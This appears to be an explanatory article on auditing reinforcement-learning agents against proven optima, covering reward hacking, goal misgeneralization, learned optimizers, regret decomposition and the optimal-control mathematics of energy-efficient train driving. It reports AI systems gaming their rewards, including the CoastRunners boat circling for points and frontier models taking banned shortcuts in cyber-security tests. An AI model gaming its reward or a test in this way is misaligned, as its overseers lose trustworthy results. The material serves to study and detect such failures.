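# Auditing Learned Agents on Problems with a Known Optimum

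## Learned agents, optimal policies and three kinds of failure

A learned agent is a computer system trained to choose actions, unlike older controllers, which follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Learned agents play games, steer robots and drive simulated trains. Their performance is hard to judge because nobody knows the best possible result for most tasks. For a few tasks, however, mathematicians have proved the best solution or computers have calculated it exactly. These include driving a train between two stations using the least energy, choosing moves in many chess endgames, and choosing between certain slot machines with unknown payouts. An auditor can give a learned agent one of these tasks and compare its result with the best possible one. The comparison may show that the agent falls short, exploits a badly written scoring rule, or has learned a goal that fails when conditions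 change.

The best-known case of a badly written scoring rule is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained the agent on CoastRunners, a video game whose aim most people take to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, however, and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents. Their agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its laps to meet them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players, and more than anyone can score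 by completing the course normally.

Clark (2025), who co-wrote the post, still thinks the case is relevant. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark sees no difference between the boat and a language model trained on some confusing reward that correlates with being helpful in conversation. The remark comes from a speech and isn't based on new measurements, but newer tests point the same way. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models all took banned shortcuts in cyber-security tests run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, even though it hadn't prompted any of them to cheat.

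### How training turns a reward into a policy

The boat agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce every such task to three signals passing between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives a *state*, which describes its situation, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, along with the next state. For a train, the state might be position, speed and time remaining, the action a throttle or brake setting, and the reward the negative of the energy drawn since the last step.

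A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for every state. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over one run of the task:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Some tasks have no last step, and for these Sutton and Barto shrink each later reward by a constant factor γ, somewhat below 1, so that the sum stays finite. Since chance can enter both the policy and the environment, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over many runs.

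Training usually begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make those that led to high returns more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts the network's many internal numbers. No person writes the resulting rule, and few people could read it.

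An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy, from every state. For tasks with finitely many states, actions and rewards, at least one such policy always exists. There may be several, but they all share the same expected returns. If v*(s) stands for the best expected return from state s, then

v*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v*(s′) ]

Here p is the probability that action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible rewards and next states. The value of a state under the best play is the expected immediate reward for the best action plus the expected value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and a computer that knows the probabilities can in principle solve them all together to find the best action in every state.

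In practice, an agent can seldom compute an optimal policy exactly. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its equations would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Agents therefore approximate, and their approximations are better for common situations because training concentrates on those. The backgammon program TD-Gammon plays with exceptional skill, yet Sutton and Barto note that it may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, ones that never arise against expert opponents. An agent can therefore earn a high average return and still have a poor policy for rare situations.

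### The written reward, the intended objective and the three failures

The *written reward* is the scoring rule that designers trained or told the agent to maximise. The *intended objective* is what the designers wanted, whether or not the rule captures it. In CoastRunners, the written reward was the game's score and the intended objective was to win the race. Sutton and Barto give a similar example from chess, in which an agent rewarded for taking pieces as well as for winning may find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

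Designers might want a learned agent to drive a train to the next platform on time, using as little energy as possible.

*Suboptimality* means scoring below the optimum of the written reward. For example, an agent with the right written reward reaches the platform on time but draws 12 units of energy on a line where the best possible run draws 10.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written reward in a way that fails the intended objective. For example, suppose the designers penalize the agent for energy use and late arrivals but forget to penalize it for a train that never arrives. The agent then earns the highest possible return by leaving the train at the first platform, where it uses no energy and is never counted as late.

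How far must a written reward stray from the intended objective before hacking becomes possible? Not far, according to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy, which corresponds to the written reward, with a true reward, which stands for the intended objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

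J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns reward for the attic alone, then cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy, and loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. If the robot earns 1 each for attic and bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen. That safe case depends on a short list of possible policies. Once policies may mix their actions at random in any proportion, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair escapes hackability only if the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

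This standard may be too strict to be much use in judging a particular agent, because it depends on whether any harmful improvement exists, even one that training may never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles, and a policy that exploits the proxy counts as reward hacking when it does worse on the true reward than typical human driving. The boat's policy also counts as reward hacking under this definition if the base policy is how ordinary players play, since most of them at least try to finish.

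*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues, under new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, if every platform on the training lines has a yellow board at its end, a train-driving agent may learn to stop at yellow boards, even though its reward is correct. On a new line with a yellow board in open country, it drives efficiently and on time to the board and stops exactly beside it, two kilometres before the platform where passengers are waiting.

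*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which an agent under new conditions does nothing sensible. (The paper calls the training reward itself the "intended objective". This causes no problem in its experiments, where the reward is assumed to be correct, but it would blur the distinction drawn above.) *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a requirement that the agent must still have the abilities it would need to achieve the intended goal. If the train agent could no longer brake accurately for a platform on the new line, its failure would be one of capability, whatever it did at yellow boards. Shah and colleagues also point out that competence can make matters worse, because an agent that skilfully follows the wrong goal can keep collecting penalties, while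 one that acts aimlessly may earn nothing.

The failures can overlap. A train that stops in the wrong place earns a poor return on the written reward, so an auditor can't distinguish it from a merely suboptimal train by score alone and needs further calculation.

### Learned optimizers

Much of the worry about learned goals goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network. The trained network may also be one, in which case there are two objectives. The training algorithm used the base objective to select the network, and the network uses what Hubinger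 and colleagues call the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below", to select its actions. A *learned optimizer* is a learned agent that searches in this way.

The two objectives need not agree. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in those mazes, so reward alone cannot determine which objective the agent learns. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects.

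Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything; its designer did the searching. In 2019, learned agents with an internal search were still largely hypothetical. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using a training method with no built-in planning. They found parts of the network's memory that hold future moves, and connections that extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and prune it where it meets a wall. Wiping the contents of the 59 parts that hold routes cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other parts.

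Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned agents of the kind Hubinger described exist. They also report a small mismatch of objectives. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values inside the network do not reflect a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes because their two ends join up sooner. The mismatch is benign, and the planning seems well established for this network. It is less clear whether the network strictly fits the 2019 definition, since its internal values only resemble an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues leave open whether modern AI agents that appear to reason optimise a goal internally.

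A comparison with a known optimum does not have to wait for an answer. It tests behaviour, so it applies to any learned agent, with or without a search inside. (Machine-learning researchers also use "learned optimizer" for a neural network that replaces a hand-written training algorithm, as Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, do, and that is a different subject.)

### Why auditors want a known optimum

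OpenAI compared its boat's score with human players' scores and with the score for following the course normally, but neither is the maximum possible score. Another circuit of the lagoon might have scored twice as much, in which case the agent was hacking its reward but was still far from maximizing it.

Even heavily studied tasks can mislead in this way. Researchers have tested learning methods for years on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which an agent learned to cartwheel and outperformed all earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. Earlier scores that had looked strong turned out to be mediocre, and cartwheeling, which an observer might have attributed to a training fault, scored higher than running. Nobody could have known either fact beforehand without knowing the optimum.

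An auditor who knows the optimum can make both judgements by calculation. The *reference optimum* is the best result, proved or computed, and the *optimality gap*, which some fields call regret, is the difference between it and the agent's result. For the train that drew 12 units where 10 would do, the gap is 2. Sometimes mathematicians can prove only a *bound*, a limit that no result can pass and that no policy may reach, so the gap to a bound may overstate how far the agent falls short. An auditor who knows the best return available after each action can also work out how much an odd choice worsened the result. On many lines, for example, the least-energy run includes shutting off power well before the station and letting the train roll, even though a driver who does this may look inattentive.

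However, the reference optimum is always defined by a particular scoring rule. The train that never leaves the platform has an optimality gap of zero under the rule its designers wrote.

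## What a proven optimum lets an auditor conclude

An auditor must know both which scoring rule a reference optimum belongs to and what kind of proof or calculation supports it, because some kinds guarantee much more than others.

### Where a reference optimum comes from

The most convenient source of a proven optimum is a closed formula that calculates the best return directly from the numbers describing the problem. *Reinforcement Learning*, a graduate textbook by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun (2022), gives a simple example. An agent crosses a map one step at a time and earns 1 on reaching a goal, with that reward multiplied by a factor γ for each step taken. If the shortest route takes d steps, the best possible return is γᵈ, or about 0.35 when γ = 0.9 and the route is ten steps long. The formula works from any starting point, but only while its assumptions hold. For example, the best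 return changes if the agent sometimes slips and lands on the wrong square.

Many problems have no such formula, but mathematicians can often prove that every optimal solution must meet certain conditions. These conditions can rule out a candidate but can't by themselves prove that one is optimal, just as a level spot on a smooth hill could be the summit or the bottom of a dip. To complete the proof, someone must also show that an optimum exists and that only one candidate meets the conditions, as mathematicians have done for the least-energy train journey. Without that proof, a published "optimal" solution may only be better than similar solutions.

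*Reinforcement Learning* includes a proof that a table of action values satisfies the Bellman optimality equations, which define values under the best play, if and only if the values are optimal. An auditor can therefore check a table from an untrusted program by substituting it into the equations, without knowing how the program produced it.

Exhaustive computation produces such a table by working backwards. On the last step of a run nothing follows, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. One step earlier, the computer adds each action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state and picks the action with the highest total. It repeats this until it reaches the start. In a two-player game, it also assumes that the opponent picks the move that is worst for the agent. The table covers every state, including those that good play never reaches, so an auditor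 can use it to judge an agent that has already made a mistake.

The computation is exact only for the model, which may differ from the real problem. A continuous problem has to be divided into a grid, and the model's probabilities may be slightly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error in the transition probabilities can, in the worst case, shift a policy's computed return by γ/(1−γ)² times the size of the error. With γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100 and the multiplier is 9,900, so probabilities that are off by a total of 0.001 in each state could shift a return by almost 10. Real errors usually have a smaller effect, but an auditor who reports a gap of 2 on that scale would need to show that model error doesn't explain it.

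A bound is the weakest reference, because there may be no policy that reaches it. If an agent earns 80 and the upper bound is 100, the agent's gap to the optimum is between 0 and 20. If another agent has earned 90, the range narrows to between 10 and 20. For unsolved problems, a bound is often the only reference available.

### Two parts of a shortfall

In a small example modelled on the boat race, an agent has 40 steps. It can circle a token that gives a reward of 1 every two steps, or walk to an exit ten steps away, which gives a bonus and ends the run. The designers want it to leave by the exit before time runs out.

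| Policy | Return if the exit pays 10 | Return if the exit pays 5 | Return if the exit pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle for all 40 steps | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Circle for 30 steps, then leave | 25 | 20 | 19 |
| Leave at once | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the trained agent circles to the end and earns 20. If the exit is worth 10, the best policy collects 15 from the token and spends the last ten steps walking to the exit, for a total of 25. The agent is then suboptimal by 5, because the reward favours what the designers want but training failed to find it. If the exit is worth 4, leaving late earns only 19, so circling to the end is optimal and the reward is at fault. More training would fix the agent in the first case. In the second, it would only make the circling more reliable, and the designers would have to raise the exit bonus above 5 instead. The agent makes the same moves and earns the same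 20 in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it.

The same reasoning works for any agent if the designers can score their intended objective. Let J be the expected return on that objective, π the agent's policy, π_I the best policy for the intended objective and π_W an optimal policy for the written reward. Then

J(π_I) − J(π) = [ J(π_I) − J(π_W) ] + [ J(π_W) − J(π) ]

The first bracket is the *design loss*, which is what the designers would lose even if the agent optimised the written reward perfectly. The second is the *execution loss*, which comes from the agent's departure from that optimum. If a run scores 1 for leaving by the exit and 0 otherwise, the circling agent falls short by 1 whether the exit is worth 10 or 4. This shortfall is all execution loss when the exit is worth 10 and all design loss when it is worth 4.

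The execution loss can be negative, unlike the design loss. An agent trained so badly that it wanders out of the exit worth 4 has an execution loss of −1, and the designers get what they wanted by luck. This can also happen less accidentally. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward often helped the true objective up to a critical point and harmed it after that. An agent that stops short of the written optimum may therefore serve its designers better than one that reaches it, so a shrinking optimality gap doesn't always mean a better result for them.

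Both brackets use the intended objective because, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the difference between the written and intended returns depends on the units and zero point of the written reward. For example, doubling the rewards for both tokens and exit would double every written return without changing which policy is best.

Designers often can't quantify what they want, but an auditor who knows the optimum of the written reward can show it to them and ask whether they would accept it. In very small worlds, researchers can link the written reward to the true objective exactly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a cleaning task in which a cheap sensor supplies the written reward, and proves an identity that connects this reward, the true objective and a cost. A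 standard neural-network agent trained on the sensor reward alone found two ways to exploit it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an earlier idea close to execution loss, the "reward-result gap". This gap can arise even with a correct reward, because the agent explores too little or its training stalls. The paper measures it by inferring which reward the agent seems to be optimising and comparing that with the intended reward. This can help to detect goal misgeneralization. Suppose training runs lasted only eight steps, too few to reach the exit, so circling was always optimal. In a 40-step run with an exit worth 10, the circling agent falls 5 short of the written optimum but matches the optimum for a reward that counts only tokens. A single match is weak evidence that the agent has learned to pursue tokens, because circling is also optimal for any exit bonus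 up to 5, but matches across many different layouts would be good evidence.

### Tracing a gap to particular decisions

An auditor who finds a gap of 5 will want to know where the agent lost it. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that answers this, now known as the performance difference lemma. With v*(s) again standing for the best expected return from state s, let q*(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a there. The loss from a single decision is

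L(s, a) = v*(s) − q*(s, a)

This is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. (Kakade and Langford use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the advantage.) For a run of T steps, the lemma is

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ L(s₁, a₁) + L(s₂, a₂) + … + L(s_T, a_T) ]

where J is now the expected return on the written reward, π* is an optimal policy for it, and E is the average over runs of the agent's own policy π. The gap is exactly the sum of the losses from the agent's decisions.

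We can see why by tracking a forecast, defined as the reward collected so far plus the best expected return from the current state. It starts at the optimal return and ends at what the agent earned. On average, an optimal decision leaves the forecast unchanged, and any other decision lowers it by that decision's loss. Chance can move the forecast up or down in one run, but these movements cancel out over many runs, so the average total loss per run equals the gap between the optimal return and the agent's average return.

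Kakade and Langford proved the lemma for infinite runs with discounted rewards. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves it for runs of fixed length, the form used here. The idea may be older than Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper, which usually gets the credit. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) describes that paper as one of the first references, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes that several earlier analyses relied on the lemma implicitly.

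The share of optimal moves is a poor measure of performance, so an auditor should add up losses instead. In the token world with an exit worth 10, the forecast starts at 25 and stays there for 30 steps, because circling is optimal until then. On step 31 the agent circles again, which leaves too little time to reach the exit, and the forecast drops to 20. Circling is then the best option for the remaining steps, so the agent makes 39 optimal decisions out of 40 and loses a fifth of the available return on the other one. An agent that leaves at once loses 15 more gradually. It loses 1 on each of its first nine steps towards the exit, since it could still turn back and circle for a while, and 6 on the step through the exit.

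The auditor can also use the lemma to look for a cause. If the whole loss falls on step 31, the agent may not know how much time is left. An agent that sees only its position and follows a fixed rule must either circle forever or leave on its first lap, and circling is better. An agent that circles therefore has no gap when measured against the best fixed rule for an agent without a clock. The reference optimum should assume the same information the agent has, or the auditor should state that it does not.

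Without a known optimum, this kind of accounting is much harder. Developers can estimate how much an agent would gain by changing its decisions in the states it visits. Kakade and Langford show that these gains may all be small while the agent is far from optimal, because the large gains lie in states that only a better policy would visit. One of their examples is a row of 50 states with a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right, so an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then it receives no reward and has no evidence of how to improve. Someone who knows the shortest route can count each wrong move immediately, since a step to the left adds two steps to the route, one to make it and one to undo it.

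Another example has only two states. As the agent learns in one state, the share of time it spends in the other falls from 20 percent to as little as one part in ten million. Meanwhile, its average reward stays flat for a long time, so a developer watching the training curve could easily conclude that the agent had learned all it could.

### When a written reward cannot be hacked

Designers can rarely be sure of avoiding design loss by choosing a reward that is safe to optimise, as the theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows. The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The reward may depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies being compared must contain an *open set*, which means that for some policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another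 policy in the set. Under these conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives all the policies the same expected return, both rank the policies in the same order.

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the reward for each action in each state is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these weighted visit counts, and each reward function has one uphill direction, which is the same at every point. If two reward functions have different uphill directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies always leaves room to take that step.

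Skalse and colleagues found that considering only policies that already score well doesn't remove the problem, because the policies within any fixed distance of the optimum still contain an open set. The same is true of policies that almost always take one particular action in each state. So even if an auditor finds that an agent is very close to the written optimum, a further small improvement in its score could make it worse at what the designers want, unless the written and intended rewards rank all nearby policies the same way.

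Unhackable rewards are easier to find for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such list and any true reward, there is a different reward that is unhackable and still distinguishes between some of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A list of two policies fails this condition because two points always lie on a line. Any two rewards that each rank one of the two policies above the other give either the same ranking or opposite rankings.

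Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward hackable in the theorem's sense is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition also counts policies that score badly on the written reward and well on the true one, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change in the process. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

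The weaker definition from *Correlated Proxies* may be more useful in an audit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as a test of the written reward. A written reward that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. When the optimum is known, this test takes one comparison. If the reference policy is that of a person who circles for a while and then leaves, the written reward in the token world is hackable when the exit reward is 4 but not when it is 10.

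Similar reversals happen when the reward is right but the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on large sets of policies, an imperfect model will almost unavoidably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The exception for finite sets of policies does not carry over either. This matters when the reference optimum is computed in a simulator, because the best policy on a simulated railway may not be the best on the real track, and an agent that scores below it in the simulator could even perform better on the real track.

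### Reading the size of a gap

Optimal policies are not always unique. If the exit in the token world is worth 5, circling to the end and leaving late both earn 20. An auditor who compared the agent's moves with only one optimal policy might report ten mistakes where there were none. Adding up losses avoids this error because every optimal action has a loss of zero. Ties also make the design loss ambiguous. Only one of the two policies does what the designers want, so the design loss is 0 or 1 depending on which one the auditor takes as π_W. Reporting both values is sensible.

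Many problems have a smooth optimum, near which large changes in behaviour reduce the return very little. For example, the largest rectangle that 40 metres of fence can enclose is a square with 10-metre sides and an area of 100 square metres. A 9 by 11 metre rectangle has an area of 99 square metres. Each side has changed by 10 percent but the area by only 1 percent, because the loss grows with the square of the error. A return within 1 percent of the optimum is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves like the optimal policy, and any difference in behaviour may matter for something the reward omits. Where the optimum depends on a deadline, a small change in behaviour can reduce the return a lot. In the token world, setting off one step too late reduces it by a fifth.

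Percentages bring a further problem. With an exit worth 10, the circling agent earns 20 out of 25, or 80 percent of the optimum. If the designers add 100 points to every run, it earns 120 out of 125, or 96 percent, for the same behaviour. To remove this effect an auditor needs a lower reference as well:

score = (agent's return − lower reference) / (optimal return − lower reference)

Suppose a policy choosing actions at random earns 5. The circling agent then scores 15/20, or 75 percent, with or without the extra 100 points. The score still depends on the lower reference. The worst possible policy in this world collects nothing, and using it as the reference returns the agent's score to 80 percent. Both choices are common. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, mention a well-known 2015 study of video games that set random play at 0 and human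 play at 1, and recent theoretical work that measures from the worst case.

### Telling harmless shortfalls from harmful ones

Marklund and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to measuring agents against the best case. Suppose an agent achieves 40 where 100 was possible. If the world without the agent would have yielded 30, the agent has done some good, and if it would have yielded 60, the agent has done harm, but the gap from the best case is 60 either way. They think the worst case is also an unsuitable reference for serious harm, because it describes a capable agent that wants to do damage. The usual fear about AI is that an agent will cause a disaster as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

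They propose two other references. The *baseline value* V₀ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designers want, drawn from the simplest probability distribution that a computer program can describe. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ V₀ − η (V₀ − V⊥)

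At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. The worked example is a 48 by 48 grid with high rewards near one square and low rewards near another. People have already moved the world close to the high-reward square and would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from the improvement people would make on their own. The orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

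The idea is more intuitive in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. If an agent replaced a player's city with random blocks, the player would lose everything of value. But the random blocks would still be better than the city the player would hate most, which in the paper's example is one where every building looks like a giant spider.

The definition is awkward in three ways. It averages over what the designers don't yet know about the world and their own preferences, so it rates a way of producing agents more than any particular agent. The orthogonal value depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to give similar results, but their argument is informal. The definition also requires the baseline to be higher than the orthogonal value, which isn't true of many solved problems. In the token game, for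 example, nobody earns anything if nobody plays, so there is nothing for an agent to undo.

The baseline value is useful even without the rest of the definition. The learned train driver from earlier draws 12 units of energy when the optimum is 10. Replacing a human driver who used 14 units still saves energy, but replacing one who used 11 increases energy use.

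## The mathematics of optimal train driving

A train must travel from one station to the next in the time set by the timetable. Its driver can hold one speed all the way and brake hard at the end, or run a little faster and then coast for several kilometres with the power off. Both runs can take the same time, but they use different amounts of energy, and mathematicians have proved which way of driving uses the least. On level track, two speeds determine the best way to drive, and an auditor can calculate them and then look for them in the record of a train's run.

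### The problem in symbols

Let x be the distance from the first station in metres, X the distance between the stations, v the train's speed and t the time since departure. All forces and energies here are per kilogram of train, so a force of 1 newton per kilogram accelerates the train by 1 m/s². The driver chooses u, the force from the motors (positive) or the brakes (negative). The train then obeys two equations:

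dt/dx = 1/v

v dv/dx = u − r(v) + g(x)

Here r(v) is the air and rolling resistance at speed v, and g(x) is the pull of gravity along the track, which is positive downhill, negative uphill and zero on the level. Researchers usually describe the run by position rather than time because gradients and speed limits change at known places, as Goverde, Scheepmaker and Wang (2021) point out in *Pseudospectral optimal train control*.

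The motors can supply a force of at most F(v) and the brakes at most B(v), so −B(v) ≤ u ≤ F(v). The train starts and finishes at rest and has T seconds for the journey, which must be more than the shortest possible time. The driver has to minimise the traction energy

J = ∫ max(u, 0) dx, from x = 0 to x = X

Braking costs nothing in this formula and gives nothing back. (J stood for expected return in the previous section. For the train it is energy, and the return is −J.)

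### Why only four ways of driving remain

The standard tool is Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and three colleagues formulated in 1961. According to *Energy-Efficient Train Driving Based on Optimal Control Theory* (Heineken, Richter and Birth-Reichert, 2023), the Japanese researcher Ichikawa first applied it to trains in 1968, for flat track and a simple form of resistance.

The principle replaces one choice about the whole route with a separate choice at every metre. To do this it puts a price on whatever carries over from one metre to the next, which for a train is time and motion. Let p be the price of time, in joules per kilogram for each second. Let θ be the value of motion, meaning the energy that one extra joule of kinetic energy now would save later in the journey, counting any time saved at the price p. The principle combines these in a single expression, called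 the Hamiltonian:

H = −max(u, 0) − p/v + θ [ u − r(v) + g(x) ]

The first term is the energy used on this metre, the second is the penalty for the time it takes, and the third is the change in kinetic energy, weighted by θ. On an optimal run, u maximises H at every point.

The theorem also gives rules for the two prices. Since the clock time t appears nowhere in H, p must stay constant along the route, so a second saved near the start is worth exactly as much as a second saved near the end. The value of motion does change:

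dθ/dx = θ r′(v)/v − p/v³

where r′(v) is the rate at which resistance rises with speed. (An extra term appears at full power or full braking if the limits F and B vary with speed.)

Each unit of traction changes H by θ − 1, and each unit of braking changes it by −θ. The best control therefore depends only on θ:

- When θ is above 1, a joule of motion is worth more than the joule it costs, and the train should use full power.
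- When θ is exactly 1, traction makes no difference to H, so this step alone does not determine u.
- When θ is between 0 and 1, motion is worth keeping but not worth buying, and the train should coast.
- When θ is below 0, extra motion is a burden because the train will only have to get rid of it, and full braking is best.

The case θ = 1 needs one more step. If it lasts for any distance, θ is not changing, so dθ/dx = 0 and the equation above reduces to

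v² r′(v) = p

For any realistic resistance, the left-hand side rises steadily with speed, so only one speed, V, satisfies the condition. The train holds V by using just enough power to balance resistance and gradient. Because p is the same everywhere, V is too. A driver who holds 20 m/s before a hill and 22 m/s after it is therefore wasting energy.

A similar borderline case occurs at θ = 0, where the train might brake gently. This case cannot last, because dθ/dx would then be −p/v³, which is never zero. Only full power, holding, coasting and full braking remain. Goverde and colleagues work through the same cases and find one exception. A train running downhill at a speed limit may brake lightly to stay within it. If the limit is below V, the train holds the limit instead of V.

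An auditor can use this result without any numbers. On a level line without speed limits, an agent that accelerates at half power or brakes gently into the station is not driving optimally, whatever the timetable.

### The price of time and the end of coasting

The condition for holding also gives p = V² r′(V), the extra energy per kilogram used per second saved. An elementary argument gives the same formula. A train that holds speed v for D metres uses D r(v) joules per kilogram and takes D/v seconds. If it goes faster by a small amount dv, it uses D r′(v) dv more energy and saves D dv/v² seconds, so each second saved takes v² r′(v) joules per kilogram. The train also has to accelerate to the higher speed, but it recovers that energy by shutting off power slightly sooner.

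Albrecht, Howlett and Pudney (2016), in *The cost–time curve for an optimal train journey on level track*, prove that the same price applies to the journey as a whole. If J is now the least energy for a journey of T seconds, then

dJ/dT = −V² r′(V)

They also prove that the curve of J against T always falls and flattens, so each extra second in the timetable saves less energy than the one before. The formula is older than their proof. Howlett (2016), in *A new look at the rate of change of energy consumption*, traces it to a 1987 text that used one particular resistance formula.

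The speed at which coasting should give way to braking, U, follows from one more property of H. On level track nothing in H depends on position, and the principle then requires H to be constant for the whole run. While the train holds V, θ = 1 and u = r(V), so H = −r(V) − p/V. At the moment braking begins, θ = 0 and u = 0, so H = −p/U. These must be equal:

p/U = r(V) + p/V

Substituting V² r′(V) for p gives

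U = V² r′(V) / (r(V) + V r′(V))

This also has a plain meaning. Suppose the driver shuts off power one metre later. The extra metre costs r(V) joules per kilogram. The train covers one more metre at speed V and one fewer at the slow end of the coast, at speed U, so it saves 1/U − 1/V seconds. A second bought this way costs

r(V) / (1/U − 1/V)

and the formula for U makes this equal to V² r′(V). If the two prices differed, the driver could save a second where it was cheap, give one up where it was dear, and arrive at the same time having used less energy.

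### A worked journey

Suppose a train with resistance r(v) = 0.01 + 0.00002v² travels 40 km on level track. Suppose also that its traction and brakes are unlimited, so it can reach any speed instantly, and that the best holding speed for the timetable is 20 m/s (72 km/h).

At 20 m/s the resistance is 0.018 and its slope r′ is 0.0008. The price of time is 400 × 0.0008 = 0.32 J/kg per second, and braking should begin at

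U = 0.32 / (0.018 + 0.016) ≈ 9.4 m/s

The distance covered while coasting is the integral of v/r(v) from U to V:

25,000 × ln(0.018 / 0.01177) ≈ 10,620 m

The coast takes about 741 seconds (the integral of 1/r(v) between the same speeds), or a third of the journey time. The train holds 20 m/s for the other 29,380 m, which takes 1,469 seconds, so the whole trip takes about 2,210 seconds. The train needs 200 J/kg to reach 20 m/s and 0.018 × 29,380 ≈ 529 J/kg to hold it, or 729 J/kg in all.

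A driver who holds a steady speed must average 40,000/2,210, or about 18.1 m/s. Reaching that speed takes 164 J/kg and overcoming resistance for 40 km takes 662 J/kg, for a total of 826 J/kg, which is 13 percent more than the optimum for the same arrival time. The steady driver loses about 22 J/kg less to resistance than the optimal driver, but loses 164 J/kg in the brakes at the end, compared with 44 J/kg for the optimal driver.

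Realistic limits on power and braking change the totals slightly but not the formulas for V and U. With the limits that Albrecht and colleagues use in their examples (3 W/kg of power and 0.3 m/s² of braking), a train with the same V and U takes about 46 seconds longer and uses about 723 J/kg.

### What the two speeds reveal about an agent

An auditor can read V and U from the log of a run and use them to calculate the two rates at which the agent was spending extra energy to save time. The table shows both rates for four ways of driving the 40 km line.

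| Holding speed (m/s) | Speed when braking begins (m/s) | Price of a second while holding (J/kg) | Price of a second from coasting later (J/kg) | Trip time (s) | Energy (J/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
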